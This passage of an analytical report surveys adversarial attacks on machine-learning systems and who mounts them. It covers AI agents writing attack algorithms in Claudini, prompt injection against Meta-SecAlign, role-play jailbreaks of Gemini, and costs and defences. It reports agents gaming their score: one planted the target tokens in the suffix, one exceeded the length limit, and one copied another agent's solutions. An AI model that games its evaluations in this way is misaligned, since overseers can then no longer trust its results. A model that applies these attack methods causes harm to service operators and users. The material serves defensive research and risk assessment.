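In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the harder job of breaking a defence starting from its source code. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences against adversarial examples and found 211 suitable ones with public code, most of which no longer ran. They got 51 versions of real defences working and added 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course, for a total of 75.

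For each defence, the agent received the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and had to return altered images. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original level. A program can check this, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge, as many chatbot results do.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. It first gets the defended model to run on an image. Then it rewrites the model so that software can compute a gradient through it, tries the fast gradient sign method to check whether the gradient is useful, and finally runs projected gradient descent. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agent got through at each step with each of three language models.

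| Step | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Compute a gradient | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Repeated-step attack | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 defences, and in 29 of those cases it never got as far as attacking. It had trouble with messy, outdated research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When a defence had a useless gradient, the agent never worked out how to fix it. In one case it invented a gradient by summing the pixel values. Giving the agent a paper that explained how to break the defence made no significant difference.

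The preprint's two best-known figures, success rates of 75% against exercise-style defences and 21% against real ones, come from different models. Carlini and colleagues added a newer model and a combination of several agents in the final version, published in July 2025.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
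| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so testing only on tidy code would have missed most of the progress. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, and current ones could probably score much higher.

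In the preprint's tests, the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an agent that usually fails can still be worth running. But the task was mostly routine expert work. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence publishable, and that attack papers tend to break eight or more at once by finding a new kind of flaw.

### Claudini

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked agents for new attack methods. They released the study in March 2026 and revised it in November. It follows a pattern called autoresearch, after a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent repeatedly edits a program to improve a measured score. Each round has four steps:

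1. The agent reads its own log, the code of earlier methods and their results.
2. It designs a new search method and programs it.
3. A test program runs the method on a fixed computing budget and reports the loss.
4. The agent saves its code, notes what to try next and starts again.

The agents began with a library of 33 methods from 2019 to 2026, including AutoPrompt, GCG, BEAST and RAILS. Panfilov and colleagues had adapted them all to a single task, which was to find a suffix that makes a model output a particular string of random tokens. Many of the original methods relied on tricks specific to jailbreaking, such as penalizing words of refusal. Those tricks are no help with random tokens, so the task measures only how well a method searches. The loss is the average over the k tokens in the string:

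L(s) = −(1/k) · Σ log p(tᵢ | s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the suffix and tᵢ is the i-th token the attacker wants. A loss of 0.12 means that the model gives each wanted token a probability of about 89% on average, and a loss of 2.12 means about 12%. The difference grows quickly with length. If the model sampled from these probabilities, it would produce the wanted ten-token string about 30% of the time at a loss of 0.12 and less than once in a billion tries at a loss of 2.12.

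The researchers ran the loop with four language models. For comparison, they used a program called Optuna to search for better settings for the most promising earlier methods. The table gives the lowest loss for each on the strings the agents worked with, and that method's loss on new strings.

| Source of the method | Strings used in development | New strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
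| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |

Claude and Kimi were far ahead, while GLM did worse than automatic tuning. Kimi's result matters for efforts to control such research because its maker, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its models. A company that sells access to an agent can refuse to let it write attacks, but it cannot control how people use a model they run themselves.

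All these results come from Qwen 2.5, the model on which the agents developed their methods. Across five models, including two that no agent had worked with, the best of Claude's methods had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier method after tuning. But on Llama 2, plain GCG with tuned settings reached a loss of 3.05, while the two Claude methods with the lowest average losses both scored above 4. On a small version of Gemma, an untuned method from 2024 beat every method the agent had written.

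### The test on Meta-SecAlign

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside material. They gave the model 50 ordinary tasks, each with a document containing an injected instruction and an optimized suffix. The attack succeeded if the model printed "Hacked" instead of doing the task.

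The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 tasks, GPT-5.5's best on 92%, and the best earlier automated method on 82%. The agents had never worked with SecAlign or on prompt injection, so they had found better general search methods rather than just exploiting a quirk of one model. In a separate test, agent-written methods also beat the earlier ones at jailbreaking an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI.

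In the study's original abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 56% for the best earlier method. They later revised this to 82%, which cut the agents' lead from 44 percentage points to 18. How impressive an agent looks depends a good deal on how much effort people have put into the methods it is compared with. Panfilov and colleagues now urge anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with well-tuned older ones.

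The perfect score also overstates what an attacker could do in practice. The researchers fed the suffixes to the model as tokens and, unlike nanoGCG, did not discard the ones that might change when pasted in as text. Making a model print one word is also much easier than making an agent send money or change a password.

### The library as raw material

Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the agents depended on earlier work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG to start from. Its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. This was also worse than the 1.70 reached by a simple automatic search over the settings of the best published method.

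The agents' most common strategy was to merge ideas from two or more published methods, and most of their versions changed only the settings of an earlier version. In separate runs, Claude and Kimi combined the same two published techniques, with different settings. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm. They thought the most original contributions were ways to get a search improving again after it had stalled.

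The open library was therefore one of the main inputs. Each published attack gives an agent another method to combine with the rest, even if that attack had seemed too weak or too slow to be worth running alone. Human researchers also recombine published techniques, but one person would need a long time to try 33 methods in dozens of combinations.

Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The loop required the agent to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person would try half-formed ideas on a small scale and look closely at the failures.

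### Agents that game the score

The agents also needed supervision. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search with the target tokens already in the suffix, which made it much easier to get the model to output them. The rules allowed this, and it gave a loss of 0.04 on new strings, better than any real method. But it did worse than the tuned earlier methods on SecAlign. The researchers told the agent to stop using it.

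In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, looked for lucky random starting points and started each search from the previous best answer. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks were no better on new targets. In a third case, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex discovered that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked up the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

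An attacker without the skill to recognise this behaviour could end up with a useless attack that had an excellent score. Preparation also partly explains the contrast with AutoAdvExBench, where the agents had to get unfamiliar code working and often failed at that stage. In Claudini, people had already converted the earlier methods to a common format, built the test program and chosen a score that a computer could calculate, so the agents could concentrate on what they were good at.

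### What an attack costs

Panfilov and colleagues measured computing budgets in arithmetic operations. To test one candidate suffix, a model needs about

2 × N × n

operations, where N is the number of weights and n is the number of tokens it processes. Computing a gradient as well triples the cost. A model with 7 billion weights that processes 50 tokens therefore needs 7 × 10¹¹ operations per test, and a budget of 10¹⁷ operations pays for about 140,000 tests.

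One set of attacks had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations each. Suppose a data-centre processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 750 seconds

That is about 12 minutes on one processor. The attacks on SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version had a budget of 10¹⁸, which would take about 42 minutes at the same speed. Real searches rarely use a processor's full capacity, so the actual times would probably be longer.

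Finding the method in the first place costs more. Each agent could run up to 100 experiments on the random strings, using five A100s, which are data-centre graphics cards from 2020. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, or 32 hours for all 100. Assuming each card rents for $2 an hour, five cards would cost about $320 for that time. The researchers ran the agents on ordinary subscriptions of $20 to $200. The search would therefore cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the final tests on newer cards and the researchers' time, which was probably the largest expense.

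Money is therefore not much of an obstacle. The attacker still needs the target's weights, access to several data-centre cards at once, and enough expertise to set up a fair test and notice when the agent is gaming it. The release includes the agent's instructions and the test program, which reduces the expertise needed. A later user can state the goal in a sentence but still has to get everything running on their own machines.

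### The case for publishing the code

Panfilov and colleagues released the attacks their agents wrote, along with the adapted earlier methods and the test program. They saw little potential for serious misuse because the new methods do not dramatically improve jailbreaking and require access to the target model's weights. They added that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy would mainly help attackers who would have found them anyway.

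The argument that gradient-based attacks are limited by the need for a model's weights is a good one for closed services, because a better search does not by itself make a surrogate model more like the target. The argument is much weaker for companies that build products on open-weight models, since an attacker can run the search on the same model.

The ablation makes the claim of limited misuse harder to accept. If agents do much better with a larger library, each release of agent-written attacks also gives the next agent a better library to work from. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automatic attack tools by what they keep for reuse, such as prompts, strategies or whole algorithms. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to write attacks. Claudini produces an algorithm that anyone can run on the next open model.

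The researchers published mainly to help defenders. *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported that adaptive attacks beat 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. Those attacks took skilled people, some of whom searched for weaknesses by hand. Panfilov and colleagues argue that an agent can now do much of this work, and that nobody should believe a defence is robust until it has withstood an agent's attacks. AutoAttack provides a similar test for image classifiers, but an agent can write a new attack for each defence.

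Other researchers quickly took up the approach. In April, *AutoRISE* (2026) applied the same kind of loop to jailbreaks in ordinary language, using AI judges instead of a loss. In May, *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a Claudini-style loop as a baseline for attacks on agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies. The paper's own system chooses and tunes known attacks, including all four from AutoAttack, and it found stronger attacks than the loop did. Where good attacks already exist, searching carefully through their settings may work better than writing new ones.

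### An agent against a new defence

Several of Claudini's creators later used the loop against their own defence, which they describe in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A language model's attention heads determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. The defence learns how far each head should turn down text from untrusted sources, such as web pages, so that the model can still read a page but is less likely to obey instructions in it.

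The researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol to break the defence on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and gave it 50 rounds. Because they had seen agents game the score, they held constant everything the agent might have used to cheat, including the suffix length, the computing budget and the test of success. They also hid the final test examples from it. The agent's best attack built on a method in its library that another agent, Kimi, had written for Claudini.

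Shilov and colleagues measured how much computing the attack needed to succeed on half of the examples. In AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent handles tasks like banking and email, the attack needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations against the new defence, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the undefended model and a version with SecAlign's training. On a second test, the new defence also increased the computing needed, by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6. The true difference may be larger because the attacking agent had tailored its attack only to the new defence.

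At the speed assumed earlier, the AgentDojo figures come to 150 seconds with the new defence and just under a minute without it. Tripling the attacker's computing time matters little when the attack was so quick to begin with. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, or about four minutes, the attack succeeded on 90% of the examples in the second test with the defence and 95% without it. These tests were also more realistic than the one on SecAlign in *Claudini*, because the researchers converted each suffix to text and back and counted only cases where the model took the action the attacker wanted.

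The defence was far more effective against attackers who could not read the weights. Shilov and colleagues tested it with RL-Hammer, a method that trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when the target follows them. The highest success rate was 97% on the undefended model, 85% on the model with SecAlign's training and 10% on the model with the new defence.

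## Who can mount these attacks, and who does

Some of the seven cases would take much more work to repeat than others. The table lists what a later attacker would need, assuming they used everything that had become public.

| Case | Skill | Model | Computing power | Contact with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack libraries | Programming, and choosing an attack that suits the model | The target's weights or a surrogate | One computer | An account or upload form |
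| Copied mail filter | Training a small network and reading email headers | A copy trained on leaked scores | One computer | Many emails to a server that returns the scores |
| NeuralHash | Programming and some knowledge of neural networks | The model on any recent Mac | One computer | Hashes from a secret list and a way into the victim's photo library |
| Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade | Installing a program or using a website | Included | A home computer, or a free server for Glaze | None, but a company has to collect the pictures |
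| Adversarial suffixes | A few lines of Python, and checking the answers | An open-weight chatbot | One graphics card, for minutes to a day | An account, and often many attempts |
| Altered pictures for chatbots | Running research code | Three free versions of CLIP | Four minutes per picture on a gaming card | One upload |
| Attacks written by AI agents | Setting up a fair test and noticing when the agent games it | The target's weights | Several data-centre cards | A way to submit the finished input |

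Almost anyone can afford the computing power for these attacks. The most expensive item is the agents' search for new methods, which costs a few hundred dollars, and people who reuse the published results avoid that cost. The tools have helped attackers least with reaching the target. Forging a NeuralHash match became easy within hours, but getting 30 forgeries into a stranger's photo library was as hard as before.

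### Who has the skill

People who cannot program can use Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, but only for the purposes the developers chose. They cannot use Glaze to attack a bank's face check, for example. Nightshade is the closest of the three to a weapon, but a lone user probably could not damage a large new model with it. AI agents that take requests in plain language, like the one from Dreadnode, may eventually give people who cannot program more choice.

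Programmers have gained the most from ready-made tools. With a library, nanoGCG or the code for O-Attack, they can repeat attacks that only specialists could carry out a few years ago. Their success depends on which models other people have made available. Pictures prepared on the free versions of CLIP fool leading chatbots most of the time, but suffixes prepared on open chatbots now mostly fail against the same services.

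Security professionals can obtain a model, or a copy of one, even when nobody offers it for download. Pearce and Landers noticed that a mail filter was leaking its scores, and Asuhariet Ygvar worked out how to extract NeuralHash. The tools automate little of this work, but a specialist who publishes the result can spare everyone else from repeating it. A system can therefore come within most programmers' reach in a day, without any change in the attack software.

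Research groups still invent most of the methods. AI agents now produce some of them, though in Claudini people had to build the test program and catch the agents cheating. Conventional hacking offers a rough comparison. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, compared human-guided and fully autonomous AI in attacks on live targets in its *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026). Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants to query a service unnoticed.

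### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Few of the people who could use these methods for crime seem to do so. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of this view. The team, which included staff from Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese (2023) later told a conference that the team had found no evidence in the database of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

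The team then presented three case studies from industry. One describes how Facebook stops spam, with four layers of defence that an attacker has to get through in turn:

1. Automation: is a program performing the action?
2. Access: did the account get its permissions legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's?
4. Application: does the content itself break the rules, for example by showing nudity?

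The image classifiers that researchers often attack belong mostly to the last layer. If each layer lets through 20% of the spam that reaches it, 0.16% gets through all four (0.2⁴). An attack that always beats the last layer would raise this to 0.8%, so Facebook would still stop more than 99% of the spam. A blocked spammer also can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post.

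This argument works well for bulk attacks but less well for a single altered picture. Someone who posts one picture normally from a genuine account gives the first three layers little to detect. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small in scale and to come from real users. A picture prepared on CLIP needs only one upload, so it would reach the part of Facebook's defences that depends most on the classifier.

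The second case study looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these by eye until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo. None of this requires a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

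Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain, because an altered page rarely reveals how it was made. Their sample of uncertain pages would also probably miss a fully successful gradient-based attack, which pushes the phishing score as low as it can, so that the detector classifies the page as safe with high confidence. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks are absent.

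The third case study was a contest in 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They could not inspect the detectors, which returned only a probability that a page was phishing. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of HTML, the code web pages are written in. They finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The person in third place, who worked alone, finished on day 12.

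Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a query count is a poor measure of how much time and expertise an attack takes. The winners' 42 days probably overstate their effort, though, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. They had planned to copy the detectors first, much as Pearce and Landers copied Proofpoint's filter, but changed their minds because the contest rewarded teams for making fewer queries. Without that rule, they might have used a surrogate.

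Microsoft's testers also concluded that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system, one of eight lessons they drew from red teaming more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. Like criminals, the testers had reason to look for easy flaws first, so their experience is a fair guide to where attackers would start. It is less useful for judging what attackers would do once the easy flaws were gone.

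Academic research gives a different impression partly because it studies different systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images in their experiments, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% included tests on a real system.

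### How many systems are exposed

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 AI practitioners, found that attacks on models had occurred in practice, including some the media had not covered. Some involved evasion, meaning inputs altered to fool a finished model. Such attacks were less common than ordinary security problems such as stolen resources. Respondents also tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures, and an evasion attack can be as simple as blurring a logo. The survey is therefore evidence that people attack models, but it does not show that anyone used gradients to do so.

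In a second survey, conducted in 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their company's system. The results appear in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Only 4.1% worked on systems that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, the conditions for a white-box attack, while 34.6% worked on systems where black-box attacks were possible. About a quarter of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, enough for most of the recent query attacks that NIST describes, and 36.5% allowed none.

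The 4.1% figure probably understates how many systems are open to gradient-based attacks. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) said they had fine-tuned somebody else's model. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate, even if the company never gives anyone access to its own version. However, attacks developed on the original don't always work on the fine-tuned version, and some of the originals may not be public.

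The survey also left out people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so it provides little information about the many businesses that have since built products on someone else's chatbot.

### A cost model for defenders

Raff, an AI researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, and two co-authors asked when a business should pay for a model that resists attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, published in 2025, compare the cost of errors with an ordinary model and a robust one:

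ordinary: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy a company gives up by making the model robust. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The analysis assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes mistakes on attacked inputs at the same rate as on other inputs.

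If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two totals are equal when z = pA. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, without counting the extra cost of training it.

Attacks usually cost more than ordinary mistakes, so a robust model can be worth using even if it is less accurate. Suppose making a model robust lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using when a successful attack costs at least 5.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If only 0.1% are attacks, the ratio has to be above 55. A company that sorts holiday photographs would not face such a ratio, but a bank might. A fraudster can move the bank's money abroad, while an honest customer can return money received by mistake.

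Everything therefore depends on p, which nobody has measured. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to estimate it for a typical company, putting the likelihood at about zero for white-box evasion, low for black-box and medium for gray-box. They call the last two "realistic" but reject white-box attacks as impractical, because anyone with that much access would have an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead.

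Raff and colleagues, however, set a very demanding definition of a white-box attacker, who must have complete knowledge of the model and its defences and a copy of the training data. Someone who downloads the open-weight model behind a commercial service has the weights but usually none of the rest, so counts as a gray-box attacker, the kind they consider most likely. Operators of services built on open-weight models therefore have more reason to worry than the paper's title suggests.

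Raff and colleagues also cite research in which gray-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time. O-Attack succeeded more than twice as often against leading commercial models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the older figure now looks low for services that interpret images.

The paper reviews eight incidents and attacks that others had described as real or practical. Only one was a crime for money. Fraudsters in China stole other people's photographs, used deepfakes to get past a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They fooled the machine-learning system by impersonating people rather than by calculating changes to pixels. Most of the other examples came from researchers, including a printed pattern worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. Raff and colleagues point out that such a hat might attract more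 attention than the wearer's face.

They still advise some organisations to take these attacks seriously now: governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

### Do attackers choose the cheapest method?

The sceptics mostly explain the lack of gradient-based crime by the resources it requires. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in 2022 that the resources go mainly into building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature, rather than into the optimization. If he is right, free libraries provide the part of an attack that already took few resources. AI agents could matter more because they can do some of the remaining engineering.

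The argument is easier to test as a formula. If attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is

cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a hand-made trick costs $1 per attempt and works 20% of the time, while a gradient-based attack costs $10 and works 80% of the time. Each success then costs an average of $5 by hand and $12.50 with the gradient-based attack. If a new tool halves the price of the gradient-based attack, a success costs $6.25, so the hand-made trick is still cheaper. If instead there is no new tool, but the company improves its filter until the hand-made trick works only 5% of the time, a success by hand costs $20, and the gradient-based attack is cheaper at $12.50.

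Ready-made tools therefore matter mainly where plain prompting, stolen accounts or ordinary editing fail. This implies that better defences against simple attacks could increase demand for gradient-based ones. Raff and colleagues similarly expect that if a company improves only its standard security and its model's accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

The seven cases give some support to this explanation. Cropping or blurring a holiday photograph would not make it match a chosen NeuralHash value, so forgers used gradients. Ordinary editing was often enough to stop a picture from matching. Artists had no simple edit that would hide their style from an image generator while leaving the picture almost unchanged, and they downloaded Glaze millions of times. People will evidently use gradient-based tools on a large scale if the tools are free and easy to use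 and nothing simpler works.

In Luo and Han's tests on chatbots, a hand-written jailbreak did far better than GCG suffixes against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An attacker who knew about both methods would therefore have no reason to install nanoGCG, even though it is free.

Using gradients to alter a picture is useful only when people have to see one thing and the model another. Otherwise, an attacker can upload an ordinary picture of whatever the model is meant to see. One use is getting a banned picture past a moderation system while keeping it recognisable to viewers. In tests, O-Attack got nearly all unsafe pictures past two leading models. Cropping, blurring and laying text over the picture are free alternatives. As moderation models get better at recognising pictures despite such edits, evading moderation may be the first use for which criminals find gradient-based attacks worth the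 effort.

Ignorance could also explain why criminals don't use these methods, since few of them read machine-learning papers. This explanation is less convincing now than it was in 2016, because CleverHans has been free for a decade and criminals have learned harder techniques in that time. But if ignorance is still part of the reason, an AI agent that suggests a suitable attack would remove it, and use could rise even if the attacks became no easier or cheaper to carry out.

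### What criminals did in 2026

Recent threat reports describe attackers who get what they want by simpler means. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said that Google had seen no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the skilled and usually state-backed groups that security companies track. Google had often seen companies and researchers try to copy models. Copying can be the first step in a surrogate attack, as it was with Proofpoint, but a competitor is more likely to want the model's abilities.

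Attackers have far easier ways to misuse chatbots than optimizing a suffix. In the May edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how they get round safety training. One group gave Gemini, Google's chatbot, the role of a security expert specialising in routers, then asked it for help in finding flaws. The Android malware PROMPTSPY similarly gives Gemini a harmless role before asking it to work out where to tap on a victim's screen. To avoid usage limits, attackers register accounts automatically and exploit free trials.

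Criminals also sell packaged AI tools, but these are a different kind of product from tools for gradient-based attacks. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, a toolkit called Xantharox, advertised as custom-made offensive AI, actually ran on public models, including Gemini, and open-source software. Thieves support this trade by stealing API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid service. In September, Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reported that attackers were also stealing cloud computing resources. Someone with a stolen account can use the service at the account owner's expense without needing a surrogate model.

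The most advanced criminals have adopted AI agents, mainly for conventional hacking. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting a growing move from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. Criminals who already run such agents could ask them to prepare a gradient-based attack, so they may soon be limited less by a lack of skill than by a lack of motive.

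None of these incidents involved a gradient-based attack, and none of the seven cases includes a confirmed criminal use of one. But threat reports cover how criminals use AI better than how they deceive it. The people who write them could easily miss a spammer who got an altered picture past a filter.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Some security researchers reply that no attacks are on record because few people are looking for them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* argues that laboratory experiments cannot reveal what attackers of AI systems are doing. Zenity sells security for AI agents and benefits if companies worry, but there are independent reasons to take the point seriously. A pure transfer attack gives the service no warning, and it goes unnoticed if nobody checks the wrong answer. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack,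 but the answers were scattered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers could not use them.

Some kinds of attack would be harder to hide. When a large fraud takes money, investigators have a reason to work out what happened, as they did at the Chinese tax office. Sellers of criminal tools have to advertise, so the researchers who exposed Xantharox would probably notice a popular product for gradient-based attacks. Evading spam filters and image moderation leaves far less evidence. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that few large thefts involve gradient-based attacks, but poor evidence about how often they get past filters.

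Companies could find out more from data they already have. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might eventually distinguish gradient-based examples from educated guesses. LightShed shows that this can work for one popular tool, Nightshade. A service could use the public code for O-Attack to make several thousand altered pictures, train a detector on them and run it over stored uploads. The detector would miss attacks made with methods unlike those it was trained on, but the people most likely to have benefited from ready-made tools are those who use them unchanged.

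## How quickly defences must respond

A company that finds a gradient-based attack in its stored uploads still has to stop the next one. How much time it has depends on how soon other people start using a new tool. The table shows what is known about this in the seven cases, with "Unknown" where nobody has published a date.

| Release | First outside use | Defender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, September 2016 | Under two years, in research | No single defender |
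| Code for copying Proofpoint's filter, September 2019 | None known | Entry in the public vulnerability catalogue after almost seven months |
| NeuralHash model, August 2021 | Hours | A statement the same day, and a postponed launch within weeks |
| Glaze, March 2023 | Unknown, but 740,000 downloads in three months | A removal method from university researchers after seven months; companies' answers unknown |
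| GCG, July 2023 | Within a year, in research | Advance notice to the companies; date of any fix unknown |
| Nightshade, January 2024 | Unknown, but 250,000 downloads in five days | A removal method from university researchers after 19 months; companies' answers unknown |
| M-Attack, early 2025 | Two months, in research | Unknown |
| Claudini, March 2026 | One month, in research | Unknown |

The research figures probably overstate the delay, because people use a tool for some time before publishing anything about it. NeuralHash was the fastest case because forgers already had the method and lacked only the model. When a release gives attackers the only thing they lack, a company should expect attacks within hours.

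The gaps in the last column don't prove that companies did nothing, because some may have made changes without announcing them.

### Why blocking one input achieves little

A company can add a known attack input to a blocklist in minutes. This stops people who copy inputs from each other, but not people who have the tool. At about 12 minutes per suffix, the speed of one set of Claudini's attacks, an attacker could make 80 new suffixes in 16 hours, none of which would be on the list. To stop these attackers, the company has to block the method, which usually means training a model to recognise it.

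Repairing a neural network takes longer than patching ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line can change it and test the parts of the program that depend on it. A neural network's mistakes come from the same weights as its correct answers, so any repair can break something else.

According to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), retraining a safety filter from scratch for each new threat costs too much, and training it further on the new threat alone can make it worse at catching old ones. The paper proposes training a separate small model for the new threat and leaving the existing models unchanged. Developers then update only the component that decides which model checks each input.

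### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Other defences take away something the attacker needs. Proofpoint's customers could remove the header that leaked the filter's scores. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service should return only "match" or "no match".

Nobody measured how much hiding the scores would have hindered the copying of Proofpoint's filter. But MetaMind's digit reader and the 11 antivirus products returned only verdicts, and attacks prepared on copies of them still succeeded between 79% and 84% of the time. Hiding scores slows copying but does not prevent it. It has few drawbacks, though administrators may miss the scores when they want to know why a filter stopped a message.

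Query limits are more effective against slower copying. The antivirus copies took at least eight million queries, which would require at least 8,000 accounts at 1,000 queries each. Attackers can register accounts automatically, so a per-account limit works best if accounts are hard to get. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key, though these requirements also put off some honest customers.

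Limits also matter for attacks that work only some of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, part of the International AI Safety Report, found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. The figures came from AI developers' own tests of prompt injection on models released up to July 2025. If the tries were independent, each would have a chance of about 6.7%:

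1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

Three tries would then succeed only 19% of the time. Tries aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. A limit on tries therefore probably helps more than estimated here against an attacker who needs feedback. It does almost nothing against a picture prepared on CLIP, because such a picture usually works on the first upload.

### Private and changing models

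Keeping a model private can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In research that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks that succeeded 100% of the time with full knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge. But the leading chatbots' image encoders are already private, and O-Attack still fooled most of the models it targeted.

A company can also keep changing its model so that a finished attack stops working. Raff and colleagues recommend this, and describe retraining every three months as a slow version. Two earlier results count against relying on it, since the antivirus copies hardly went out of date in seven months and CLIP was still a useful surrogate after five years. Retraining on similar data probably produces a model with similar weaknesses. A company would have to change which features the model uses, and none of the studies of commercial chatbots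 tested whether switching between different encoders does that.

Cylance could not keep its antivirus model private, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable defences Cylance had.

### The price of adversarial training

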